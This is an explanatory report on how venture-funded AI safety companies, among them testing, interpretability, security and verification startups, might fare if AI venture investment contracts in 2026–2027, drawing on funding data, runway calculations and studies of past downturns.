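# Venture-funded AI safety companies and a contraction in AI investment

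## Which companies are these, and how does venture money keep them going?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through error, misuse or behaviour that their developers never intended. Charities, universities and AI developers paid for most of the early work. In the 2020s a growing number of private companies have tried to make a business of it. Most of them deliberately spend more than they earn and cover the gap with venture capital, which is money from investors who buy shares in young private companies and hope to sell those shares later at a large profit. A contraction, or pullback, is a sustained fall in the money venture investors put into AI companies or in the number of deals they make. It would show how much of the AI safety business can survive on sales.

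### What the companies sell

They fall into four rough groups.

- Labs that promise safe advanced AI build powerful models themselves, on the theory that careful developers should be at the front. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a large business selling access to them. Safe Superintelligence describes itself as having "one goal and one product", a safe AI far more capable than people, and it still had nothing on sale in July 2026, as Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported.
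- Interpretability companies sell research and tools that explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. The main example is Goodfire.
- Testing companies sell evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, and red teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points. Irregular and Alice both do this for leading AI labs.
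- Sellers of AI security or governance software help ordinary businesses control the AI they have already installed. Zenity, an Israeli company, is one.

Zenity's product illustrates how far this last kind of work is from that of the labs. Its software watches what a client's AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) do inside the client's systems, and blocks or alters actions that stray from an agent's purpose. Zenity focuses most on regulated industries such as banking, telecoms, health care and energy, according to *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round* (Gordon, 2026).

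A company can belong to two groups. Alice, for instance, tests models for AI developers and also sells protection to online platforms. The grouping still separates companies fairly well by who pays them, which is what matters in a contraction.

Two neighbours do similar work without venture money. Nonprofits are one. METR, which measures what the most advanced AI agents can do, runs on donations plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it does use large amounts of free access to their models. The safety teams inside large developers such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the other. Such a team has no investors of its own. It has a budget, and its fate depends on its employer's finances and priorities. (Anthropic's safety researchers are in this position too, inside a company that belongs on the list above.)

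Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not choose. In January 2026 it announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose that its directors must weigh (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors, set up a product team to sell monitoring of AI coding agents, and kept some philanthropic support for its governance work and part of its research. It also reserved two board seats, one of them for when the board grows to six, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. It said it made the change because demand for its work was growing and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit.

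BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, estimates in its essay *AI safety needs startups* that about $190 billion of venture capital went into AI in 2025. One new AI company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, which is comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give out in a year. BlueDot also argues that sales are a useful check on whether anyone wants the work, but concedes that safety products can be hard to sell.

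### Rounds, valuations and the hunt for a few large wins

A venture round is a sale of new shares in a private company to investors. The first substantial round is usually called the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B, Series C and so on. The letters show the order of the rounds and very little else. Chittum (2026), in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances*, reports that billion-dollar Series A rounds, once unheard of, now happen.

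In each round, the company and its investors agree on a valuation, a price for the whole company. The pre-money valuation is the price before the new cash arrives, and the post-money valuation adds the cash. The investors' share is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation. For example, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million Series B at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that is a post-money figure, the new investors bought 12% of the company, close to the 12.9% that the median company sold at Series B in 2025, according to Walker's *State of Private Markets* (2026).

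Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so investors mostly get their money back at an exit, when another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange. As Anthropic prepared to go public in November 2026, Garfinkle (2026) reported in *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* that exits were still rare among unicorns, the private companies worth $1 billion or more.

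Most venture investments fail or do little better than return the money, and a handful pay for the rest. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) tracked the careers of American venture investors from 1996 to 2025. Only 38% of those who had made at least one investment ever had a successful one, and the top 5% of investors earned about 90% of roughly $1.2 trillion in net profits. Skill or access could explain part of this concentration among investors, but returns are also concentrated among companies. An earlier study cited in the paper examined one venture firm's whole portfolio and found that about 8% of the investments produced about 55% of the gross returns.

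Suppose a venture fund invests $10 million in each of 20 companies and wants to triple its $200 million. Twelve companies fail, and six return exactly what they received, $60 million in all. The last two must then return $540 million between them, or 27 times the investment in each. If the fund owns 10% of each at the exit, each has to be worth $2.7 billion. A testing company that becomes a steady business worth $100 million would be a success by most standards, but it would only return the fund's $10 million. A safety company that takes venture money therefore commits to trying to become very large, and it has to spend accordingly.

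The companies must keep going back to investors because each round funds them for only a limited time. A founder who expects the company to be worth more in two years prefers to sell few shares now and more later at a better price, and investors would rather see progress before they commit more. The standard advice is to expect a new round every 18 to 24 months, according to Walker (2026). In *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*, Walker examined 9,843 rounds by American startups that keep their share records with Carta. The median gap between seed and Series A was 1.9 years at the end of 2025. Gaps had lengthened after 2021, when interest rates rose and funding collapsed, and had begun to shorten again by early 2026.

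### Runway

How long a company can wait for its next round is a matter of division. Net burn is the cash it loses each month after counting what it earns, and runway is the number of months it can continue before its cash runs out:

runway = cash / (monthly spending − monthly gross profit)

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, such as the computing that a product uses. Monthly spending here means all other costs, mostly salaries, research computing and rent.

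Consider a hypothetical company with $50 million in the bank. It spends $2.5 million a month and makes $0.5 million a month in gross profit, so its net burn is $2 million a month and its runway is 25 months. If its gross profit halves, net burn rises to $2.25 million and the runway falls to about 22 months. The drop is small because gross profit covered only a fifth of the company's spending. Cutting spending by $1 million a month would double the original runway to 50 months, but in a company that mostly pays for researchers and computing, that would mean cutting research.

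The formula treats spending as fixed, but it rarely is. Companies tend to hire after raising money, so their runway usually turns out shorter than the formula gives on the day of the announcement.

### What a bad round or a bad sale costs

A company that is running low on cash may have to accept a down round, which is a venture round at a lower valuation than the one before. Existing shareholders then give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Say the invented company was valued at $1.2 billion in its last round and now needs $50 million. At that valuation, the company would be worth $1.25 billion after the investment, and the new investors would own 4% of it. If the valuation has dropped to $200 million, the company would be worth $250 million after the investment, and they would own 20%.

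| Pre-money valuation | Money raised | Post-money valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | $50 million | $1.25 billion | 4% |
| $500 million | $50 million | $550 million | 9% |
| $200 million | $50 million | $250 million | 20% |

A fall to $200 million is severe, so the middle row shows a smaller one. Brex, a financial technology company, reached a peak valuation of $12.3 billion during the pandemic and later sold to the bank Capital One for $5.2 billion, about 58% less, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars*. The same percentage fall would take the invented company from $1.2 billion to roughly $500 million.

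In all three rows the company receives the same $50 million and the same extra months. Many companies have survived a down round. Down rounds made up 22% of rounds at their peak in 2023 and 11.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026). The founders and staff end up with a smaller share of a company that is worth less, and options to buy shares at the old price may become worthless. That is a problem for a safety company, since the chance to offer shares is one of the hiring advantages over nonprofits that BlueDot lists.

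If no investor will fund the company at a price it can accept, it may have to sell itself. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares with a liquidation preference, which is the right to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything. Suppose a company has raised $200 million in total, for 40% of its shares, and sells for $250 million. A 40% share of the price would be $100 million, so the investors use their preference and take $200 million instead. The founders and staff, who own the other 60%, receive $50 million rather than the $150 million they would have received without the preference.

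With these numbers, the preference stops mattering only if the company sells for more than $500 million, because the investors' ordinary 40% share is then worth more than $200 million. If it sells for $200 million or less, everyone else gets nothing.

Some terms are harsher. Under a "participating" preference, the investors would take their $200 million and then 40% of what remains, leaving $30 million for everyone else. Under a preference of twice the investment, they would take the whole $250 million. Fenwick's *Venture Beacon Q1 2026 Report* (2026), from a law firm that tracks deal terms, found that both were still rare. Sales below the last valuation are more common. Of the 15 unicorns that exited in the third quarter of 2026, ten did so for less than their latest private valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations*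 (2026). That comparison uses valuations that exclude the money raised in the latest round, so if anything it undercounts exits below the last valuation.

### Two ways a contraction gets through

The most obvious danger in a contraction is that investors stop funding the company and it has to live on the cash it holds. BlueDot argues that venture-backed companies are safer here than nonprofits, which depend on a few grantmakers, because when one investor loses interest many others remain. That seems right when a single investor changes its mind, but the argument is much weaker in a contraction, when investors lose interest together and for the same reasons. Even if the money returns, it may not help a company that ran short in the meantime. Walker notes that investors in early 2026 seemed keener on new AI startups than on a business that had raised its seed round four years before.

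A contraction can also reach these companies through their customers. Some sell to businesses that depend on the same investment boom and may cut their orders when their own funding tightens. Alice (2026) counts eight of the top ten AI labs as clients. Irregular (2025) named OpenAI and Anthropic as partners when it announced its $80 million raise, although Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* also mentions work with the British government. Relying on a few buyers for most of a company's revenue, known as customer concentration, is riskier when those buyers all depend on the same source of money. Zenity's bank and energy customers have other sources of income, so a fall in AI investment would reach them late and indirectly, if at all.

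The two channels affect different companies. The invented company above lost under three months of runway when its gross profit halved. If its gross profit were $2 million a month instead of $0.5 million, with the same cash and spending, it would have 100 months of runway and hardly need investors. Halving that gross profit would cut the runway to 33 months. That is still more than the 25 months the original company had before its gross profit fell, so sales are the better protection, but a company that relies on them has far more to lose through its customers.

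Sometimes a single decision could close both channels. Zenity's August 2026 round included SoftBank's Vision Fund 2, and Gordon quotes the security chief of SoftBank Corp., the group's telecoms business, as saying that Zenity lets his company deploy AI agents with confidence. SoftBank is a strategic investor, one that invests partly for business reasons, and its group is apparently also a customer. If the group decided to spend less on AI, Zenity could lose a buyer and a backer at once. A company that loses a buyer also has weaker sales to show in its next round, in a market where investors can be choosy.

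## Has AI venture funding begun to contract?

Investors put 2.8 times as much money into AI companies in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, but they made about a fifth fewer investments. Since the end of September, shares in listed AI companies have fallen sharply and rebounded, and at least one big builder of AI data centres has faced much higher borrowing costs. Private funding rounds react slowly to such changes, so any effect may not appear in venture statistics until well into 2027.

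### Private money up to September

Several firms track global venture funding, and their totals differ because they count different things. The research firm CB Insights, for example, lists a $2.2 billion investment in Liverpool Football Club among Europe's largest rounds of the third quarter, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) reports that Crunchbase, a startup database, counted $510 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than the $440 billion it counted in all of 2025. *Venture Pulse* (2026), a quarterly survey by the accounting firm KPMG, has higher figures than Crunchbase for both the first and second quarters, and Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) gives KPMG's figure for the third.

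| Worldwide venture funding, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | $305 billion | $205 billion | $159 billion | $679 billion |
| KPMG | $332.9 billion | $227.4 billion | $170.9 billion | about $731 billion |
| CB Insights | about $291 billion | about $220 billion | $187.2 billion | $698.3 billion |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others. Crunchbase's three quarterly figures add up to $669 billion, which is $10 billion less than the nine-month total from *资本即产能* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The most likely reason is that Crunchbase adds rounds it hears about late. If so, its figure for the latest quarter will usually be a little too low.

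Venture funding in the third quarter was barely half that of the first, by KPMG's count, but OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the drop. The two companies raised $217 billion in the first half, 43% of everything Crunchbase counted. In the third quarter OpenAI raised about $10 billion and Anthropic apparently raised nothing. All other AI companies together raised about $88 billion a quarter in the first half and about $93 billion in the third quarter, based on CB Insights' figures for AI funding.

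The third-quarter figure for 2026 is also about 42% higher than the $120.7 billion that KPMG (2025) first reported for the same quarter of 2025. AI companies took 64% of the third quarter's funding by Crunchbase's count, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). That was less than in the previous two quarters but 14 percentage points more than a year before. In the United States alone, the data firm PitchBook and the venture industry's trade association counted $515.8 billion over the nine months, of which a record 82.7% went to AI, as Dominguez (2026) noted in *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3*.

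However, CB Insights counted almost 23,500 deals worldwide in the nine months, 18.1% fewer than a year earlier. AI deals fell more, by 21.4% to about 8,200. Late reports will reduce that decline somewhat but are unlikely to erase it. KPMG (2026) counted 8,440 deals in the second quarter, up from the 7,579 it first reported for the third quarter of 2025, but those are different seasons and the counts cover all industries. This report has an AI deal count from only one of the three firms, CB Insights, so the evidence for a contraction in AI deals rests mostly on that count.

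### How a record total can hide a shortage

Suppose that in one year nine small companies raise $3 million each and one large company raises $1 billion. The next year, only six small companies raise $3 million each, and the large one raises $2 billion. Total funding almost doubles, from $1.03 billion to $2.02 billion, while the number of companies funded falls from ten to seven.

Venture funding in the third quarter was concentrated in large rounds. The 299 rounds of $100 million or more raised $149.2 billion, about 80% of CB Insights' total. Roughly 6,600 other deals raised about $38 billion, an average of less than $6 million each, or slightly more if deals of undisclosed size are excluded. Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion round equaled 13% of what those smaller deals raised together. Zenity's $125 million round in August was also among the 299, so companies that sell safety are divided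 between large and small rounds in the same way as the rest of the market.

The average deal over the nine months was $49.8 million, up from $23 million in 2025. The median deal rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million. Small companies that find investors are therefore getting slightly more than before, but fewer small companies are finding them.

US funding is even more concentrated, with rounds of $100 million or more taking 87.5% of the money in the first half (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). Existing shareholders in companies that last raised money in 2021 were selling to other investors at a 59.1% discount. 虎嗅网 puts the share of funding that went to early-stage companies at 12.5% and reports that the number of new venture funds was the lowest since 2011. The number of funds may matter more to a small safety company than the total they hold,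 because a giant fund has little reason to invest only $2 million.

High prices for new startups can mislead in the same way. Dominguez summarises an analysis by Nnamdi Iregbulem, who estimated that startups raising new seed rounds are valued at ten times the median startup already at the seed stage. Only about 4% of seed-stage startups move on to the next stage in a given quarter. If that rate held for two years, the usual gap between rounds, about 72% would not have raised their next round, even during a boom.

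Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, reported that the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell for a second consecutive quarter, even as the wider American venture market did well. AI security is popular with cybersecurity investors, but they are backing fewer new companies overall.

### Listed shares fell in the autumn and then rebounded

Public markets turned down earlier. By late November, AI shares had been under pressure for about a month, and investors gave several reasons. Estimates of AI spending in 2026 topped $1 trillion, and many investors doubted that returns were arriving quickly enough to justify it. Some feared political obstacles to building data centres. The chipmaker Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then reinstated him on 23 November. The Federal Reserve had also raised interest rates once in 2026 and,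 Garfinkle reported, was considering another increase in December.

Anthropic went public during this period, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it first proposed. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). After its banks used their option to buy extra shares, the offering had raised $93.5 billion, more than any previous listing.

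Anthropic's shares lost more than 11% the next day. The Nasdaq fell over 3% in the same session, erasing its gains for the year, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026). The S&P 500 and Dow share indexes ended that week in a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, and Nvidia had its worst week since 2008. On 24 November Anthropic's shares dropped below their $83 offer price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Their low that week was $73.85, a third below the price of the first trade.

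Investors mostly blamed the fall in Anthropic's shares on the market or the price rather than the business. One portfolio manager quoted in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) thought buyers were "just skeptical of this market". Another noted that the valuation, about 40 times the past year's sales, assumed years of rapid growth. A third, quoted in Dina (2026), *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, said the shares had probably been too expensive from the start, "like most IPOs" (initial public offerings, in which companies first sell shares on a stock exchange).

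The shares then recovered. On 27 November they rose 11% to about $92, while the S&P 500 was heading for its best week in three years, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic Shares Jump 11% Back Above $83 IPO Price*. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and reached about $122 on 3 December, for a valuation near $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). That price was 47% above the offer price.

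Some of the rebound may have come from index funds, whose purchases have little to do with opinions about AI. These funds have to buy whatever joins the index they copy, and the analytics firm Intropic expected them to take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. The index company MSCI added Anthropic at the close on 30 November, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. A price that went from $111.50 to $74 and then to $122 within two weeks is poor evidence of a lasting change in either direction.

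### Lenders are more worried than shareholders

Many companies that build data centres borrow heavily. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, is the most visible example. By October its bonds yielded 15%, so a buyer at the going price would earn 15% a year if CoreWeave paid in full. Lenders ask for that much only when they see a serious risk that a company will not pay. CoreWeave's business plan needs borrowing rates closer to 6%, according to Dominguez's summary of a report in the newsletter Newcomer.

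The Bank of England gave a broader warning in late November, which Reuters covered in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought share prices still looked stretched on some measures despite the recent falls. Anthropic's listing is an example of this circularity. Alongside the public offering, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft, which make chips or run data centres of the kind Anthropic needs, bought $26 billion of its shares privately. If Anthropic's orders disappoint, these firms lose sales and their investment loses value.

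Safety startups have little to do with the bond market, but some of their customers depend on it. If data-centre builders cannot borrow cheaply, computing becomes scarcer or more expensive for the AI labs. Anthropic alone has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, and labs can cut outside testing contracts more easily than commitments that large.

### How a fall in listed shares reaches private companies

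Private companies have no daily share price, so a bad week on the stock market affects them later and indirectly, in several ways.

By late November, many AI and infrastructure companies had pushed their listings into 2027, according to The Korea Times, and OpenAI had indicated that it might go public that year. The data-centre company Firmus, which had aimed for a valuation of $30 billion, had already withdrawn its listing. A company that delays its listing may need another private round in the meantime, which puts it in competition with much smaller companies for the same investors' money.

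Falling stock prices can also lower private valuations, because private investors often value a company based on what the stock market pays for each dollar of a similar company's sales. At 40 times annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscription contracts, a hypothetical security company with $10 million of ARR is worth $400 million. If listed AI companies lose a third of their value and private investors follow, the multiple drops to about 27 and the company is worth $267 million. It would have to increase its ARR by half, to $15 million, to avoid a down round. Few small companies get 40 times their revenue, but the proportions are the same at any multiple. A lab with no revenue can't be valued this way, so its price depends almost entirely on what investors feel such labs are worth.

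The slowest route is through limited partners, the investors such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families that supply venture funds with money. They commit money to new funds partly out of what the old ones have paid back, so when few companies list or sell for good prices, the next funds are smaller. This was a problem well before the autumn. KPMG reported that venture funds worldwide had raised only $80.7 billion by the end of September 2025 and were heading for a worse year than 2024, itself the weakest in eight years.

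Corporate investors have helped to fill the gap. 虎嗅网 attributes 87.9% of the money in American AI venture deals to them, though that figure presumably counts the whole of any round in which a corporation took part. It also reports that Nvidia put more than $40 billion into AI companies in the first four months of 2026. Dependence on companies like Nvidia makes the private market more sensitive to the public one. If their shares fall or their shareholders grow impatient, these companies can stop investing at the next board meeting, while an ordinary venture fund holds commitments that its limited partners have already signed.

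A contraction would take several quarters to show up in venture funding. Investors agree on a round weeks or months before it is announced, and funds that raised money in 2024 and 2025 still have to invest it. A private company's valuation stays at its last figure until it raises again. Early shareholders in a newly listed company usually agree not to sell for some months, so what venture funds earn from Anthropic will depend more on its share price in 2027 than on its price in the first two weeks of trading.

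That delay explains much of the difference between two reports from the autumn. In October, The Information's *The Party Is Still Going Strong for Private Tech* described an extreme gap in mood, with Wall Street worried about AI borrowing while private investors carried on. In November, Garfinkle reported in Fortune that private investors were under strain. Emily Zheng, an analyst at PitchBook, told her that the market for listings was still closed to all but a very select group, such as SpaceX and Anthropic. Acquirers were also driving hard bargains. The software company Airtable sold for $1.28 billion, 89% below its 2021 peak valuation of $11.7 billion.

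Both accounts can be right, because fashionable companies can raise money easily even while investors rarely get it back. Zheng described "a strange mix of high prices, low liquidity", meaning that shares were expensive but hard to turn into cash. Most of the strain she described is also old. She said that, without the few giant listings, the value of exits in 2026 was at the same constrained level as in every year since the pandemic. The Fortune report is therefore weak evidence that a contraction had begun, but good evidence that venture funds were poorly placed to withstand one. Zheng expected a strong performance by Anthropic's shares to encourage deals and a weak one to cast doubt on AI valuations generally. By that measure, conditions looked better in early December than in late November.

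### Could small safety companies still raise money?

Two did so during the worst weeks for AI shares. Both work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program follows its rules in every case, not just the ones someone thought to test. Specialists used to need months or years to write such proofs by hand, but AI has made the work much faster.

The larger company is &Truth, a public benefit corporation founded in early 2026 by the computer scientists Clark Barrett of Stanford and Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore and the financier Chris Hsu. On 29 October it announced $70 million in seed funding, about twenty times the median venture deal. It had no product or customers to show. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* notes that the company named none of its investors and described them only as leaders in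 AI safety and venture capital.

Sequent, a London company, announced a $2.2 million pre-seed round on 25 November, the day after Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price. One of its founders, Ramana Kumar, did safety research at Google DeepMind. Its tool uses AI to search for proofs and a separate, non-AI program to check every step. It already has a paying customer, the cryptocurrency exchange Curve, which lost money in 2023 when attackers exploited a flaw that Sequent's other founder had accidentally introduced into a programming tool. One of the round's two lead investors was Metaplanet, the investment firm of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also led Anthropic's Series A (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*).

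These rounds show that some small safety companies could raise money in the autumn, but they are weak evidence about the others, because startups usually announce only the rounds they close. The terms were probably settled before the shares fell furthest. The little public information about the backers suggests that both companies raised money from people who care about AI safety for its own sake and might have invested even in a bad market. The rounds therefore don't show whether a venture fund looking only for a return would still back a young safety company after a fall in listed shares.

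Both companies will have to raise money again, and how soon depends on the size of their first round. If Sequent spent $100,000 a month more than it earned, its $2.2 million would last 22 months, to about September 2028. &Truth could lose $2 million a month and its money would still last 35 months, to the autumn of 2029. Companies have to start looking for investors well before their cash runs out, so Sequent would be looking in early 2028, when a contraction that began in 2027 could still be under way.

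## What did earlier contractions do to venture-backed companies?

When venture money became scarce in the past, investors mostly kept supporting the companies they had already funded and took on fewer new ones. Young companies doing original research lost the most. Some sound businesses also failed to raise money because their investors had lost heavily elsewhere.

### New companies lose funding first

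Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, matched four decades of American venture deals to 2.68 million patents and compared recessions with normal times. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% and the money invested in them fell by 39%. The number of late-stage deals hardly changed. The money invested in them seemed to fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

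The early-stage decline came entirely from companies that were new to the lead investor. The share of deals led by an investor who had already backed the company was 3.4 percentage points higher than usual. Existing backers give a startup limited protection, though, because startups usually look for a new lead investor at each stage. Sequent already has backers, for example, but it would be new to nearly every other investor it approached.

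The decline can also be quick. In the four months after 4 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors made 34% fewer early-stage deals a week than in the previous five months.

Howell and colleagues found that patent quality fell during recessions among startups that had last raised money either during the recession or more than six months before it. Quality held up among those that had raised in the six months before the recession, which probably had more cash left. If the only problem had been a shortage of good ideas, quality should have fallen in both groups. The shares of venture deals going to biotechnology and consumer goods also stayed about the same, although demand for consumer goods is much more sensitive to recessions than demand for biotechnology. Both results suggest that the supply of money matters a great deal, though neither rules out a fall in the number of good ideas to fund.

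In normal times, a patent from an early-stage venture-backed company was 2 percentage points more likely than the average patent to be among the most cited 1%, but this advantage halved in recessions. The decline came from a change in the mix of companies, as those that filed patents in both good and bad times did not become less inventive. A later version of the paper, retitled *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traced the pattern to startup hubs. In downturns, investors there were more likely to move early-stage money to less innovative companies that were closer to making a profit.

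Among AI safety companies, this favours one selling software that controls AI agents over one that needs years of interpretability research before it has much to sell. Late-stage companies probably held up partly because many were close to covering their costs. Safe Superintelligence raises money on the scale of a late-stage company but is not close to covering its costs, which makes it harder to place.

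The evidence on stages is mixed. Pianeselli (2019), in *How did U.S. venture capital react to the crisis?*, found nearly the reverse during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Investors reduced their exposure to later-stage companies, while early-stage investment generally rose or stayed level. Howell and colleagues checked that no single recession drove their result, so the 30% figure is a reasonable average, but individual recessions can differ from it. An AI contraction could also happen without a recession. Investors could then move their money into other industries, which is harder when everything is falling at once.

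### Why investors refuse companies they like

Venture investors in a young company depend on other investors to fund its later rounds. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021), a review of research on venture cycles, calls the danger that this money will not come "financing risk".

Suppose an investor is considering putting $10 million into a startup that will need another round in two years. If the startup gets that round, the investor's stake will be worth $12 million on average, after allowing for the chance that the product fails. If it doesn't, the stake will be worth nothing. With a 90% chance of a next round, the stake is worth $10.8 million today and the investor accepts. With a 70% chance, it is worth $8.4 million and the investor refuses, although nothing about the startup has changed. The refusal also makes other investors more doubtful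 about similar startups, so fear of a funding shortage can help cause one.

Financing risk is worst for companies that need many more rounds before sales can support them. A startup can reduce this risk by raising enough at once to reach that point. This is one reason for a safety company to raise more money than it currently needs while the market is good, although doing so means selling a larger stake early.

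Janeway and colleagues also describe research that may help explain why total funding set records in 2026 while the number of deals fell. Since 2014, industries that received more late-stage money in very large rounds have tended to see fewer early-stage startups funded. The suggested reason is that a few large funds can oversee only a limited number of companies, so they put extra money into bigger rounds rather than more rounds. Early investors then concentrate on the startups most likely to win one of those rounds. If this is right, some small safety companies could already be short of funding for reasons unrelated to a contraction.

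### Losses elsewhere in the portfolio

The collapse of internet companies in 2000 offers a test of whether a sound company can suffer from its investors' other bad investments. *Propagation of Financial Shocks* (Townsend 2015) studied venture-backed companies outside information technology, such as medical businesses, whose investors also held internet companies.

In theory these companies could have gained when their investors' other companies declined. Suppose a fund has $100 million left and must spend all of it on two equally promising companies. With diminishing returns to extra money, it gives each $50 million. If one company's prospects then halve, the fund moves $30 million to the other in a simple model of Townsend's. The result can reverse when the investor also has to raise its next fund, because pension funds and endowments commit less after heavy losses in the current one. Expecting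 a smaller next fund, the investor saves its remaining money and may cut back on both companies.

Townsend found that the harm was the larger effect. After the bubble burst, the chance of raising another round fell significantly more for companies whose investors had been heavily exposed to the internet. One set of estimates implies that, relative to before the crash, companies whose investors had put half their money into internet startups raised their next round at a rate roughly 30% lower than companies whose investors had put in none.

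Townsend compared venture investors in the same company and found that those with more internet exposure were less likely to take part in its next round. Because these investors had all backed the same company, the difference cannot come from internet-focused investors having chosen weaker medical companies.

Losses on a pension fund's other investments can lead it to commit less to venture funds, even when its venture investments are doing fine. For example, a pension fund might have $100 billion, with its target of 15% in venture funds. If its other investments fall by 20% while its venture holdings stay on the books at $15 billion, its total drops to $83 billion and the venture share rises to 18%. That is above its target, so it has a reason to make no new commitments.

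Among safety companies, Zenity is in a similar position to Townsend's medical companies, since its customers are mostly outside AI but its backer SoftBank has invested very heavily in AI. Companies that sell mainly to AI labs would be worse off, because the same shock would hit both their investors and their customers.

### Startups first funded in a boom

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) examined what had happened by the end of 2010 to 12,285 American startups that received their first seed or Series A funding between 1985 and 2004. They sorted the quarters by how many startups received first funding in each.

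| | First funded in busy quarters | First funded in quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on a stock exchange | 10% | 13% |
| Average valuation at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed in first three years, listed companies | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Startups first funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for those first funded in a fairly quiet one (the 25th), after allowing for industry, period, location, the startup's age and the size of its first round. Leaving out startups funded in 1998 to 2000 cuts the estimated effect by more than half, so the internet bubble explains much of the effect but not all of it.

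The surviving companies that were funded in booms were worth more when they listed, even compared with others that listed in the same year, and other inventors cited their patents more often. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors take bigger risks in booms. If investors had only become careless, the survivors should have been no better than usual. The same investors changed their behaviour from one period to the next, so the pattern does not come only from inexperienced newcomers, although the newcomers' successes were smaller.

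Busy periods might simply be times when riskier technologies are available. To separate the effect of money from that of technology, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established businesses, but they raise money from the same pension funds and endowments as venture funds. A rise in their fundraising therefore predicts more venture money but is a poor indicator of new technology. The effects were even larger when measured this way, which supports the view that plentiful money itself leads investors to fund riskier startups.

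Bankruptcy is a narrow measure of failure because many venture-backed companies quietly stop growing without a public collapse. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also counted companies still private more than five years after their last funding round, the failure rate for the whole sample rose from 27% to 55%.

It is unclear whether the safety companies of 2026 count as having been funded in a busy market. Money for AI was extremely plentiful, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured how busy a market was by the number of startups funded, and the number of AI deals was falling. A safety startup that raised a large first round with no product, as &Truth did, at least resembles the experimental companies that investors back in booms.

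Employees carry some of the risk too. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, linked 39,000 American startups to the online career histories of more than 700,000 graduates. When local venture funding in an industry was twice as high at the time of hiring, a new employee was 3.5 percentage points more likely to have left within two years. Scientists and engineers then advanced more slowly, falling about nine months behind over five years. Business staff fell behind much less, and people whose skills were tied to a particular generation of technology fell behind more. Bai studied hiring in booms rather than dismissals in contractions, but the finding is relevant to interpretability researchers because their skills are specialised and a contraction would also hurt their most obvious other employers, the AI labs.

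### Cybersecurity after 2021

Cybersecurity is the closest commercial comparison because its companies also sell protection against potential harms. Venture funding for the sector was above $20 billion in 2021, fell in 2022, and by most counts was below $10 billion in 2023. It partly recovered in 2024 and grew again in 2025.

Worldwide spending on security products and services was well over $150 billion a year and kept rising in 2022 and 2023, while venture funding fell by more than half. The contraction therefore affected security startups mainly through their investors rather than their customers.

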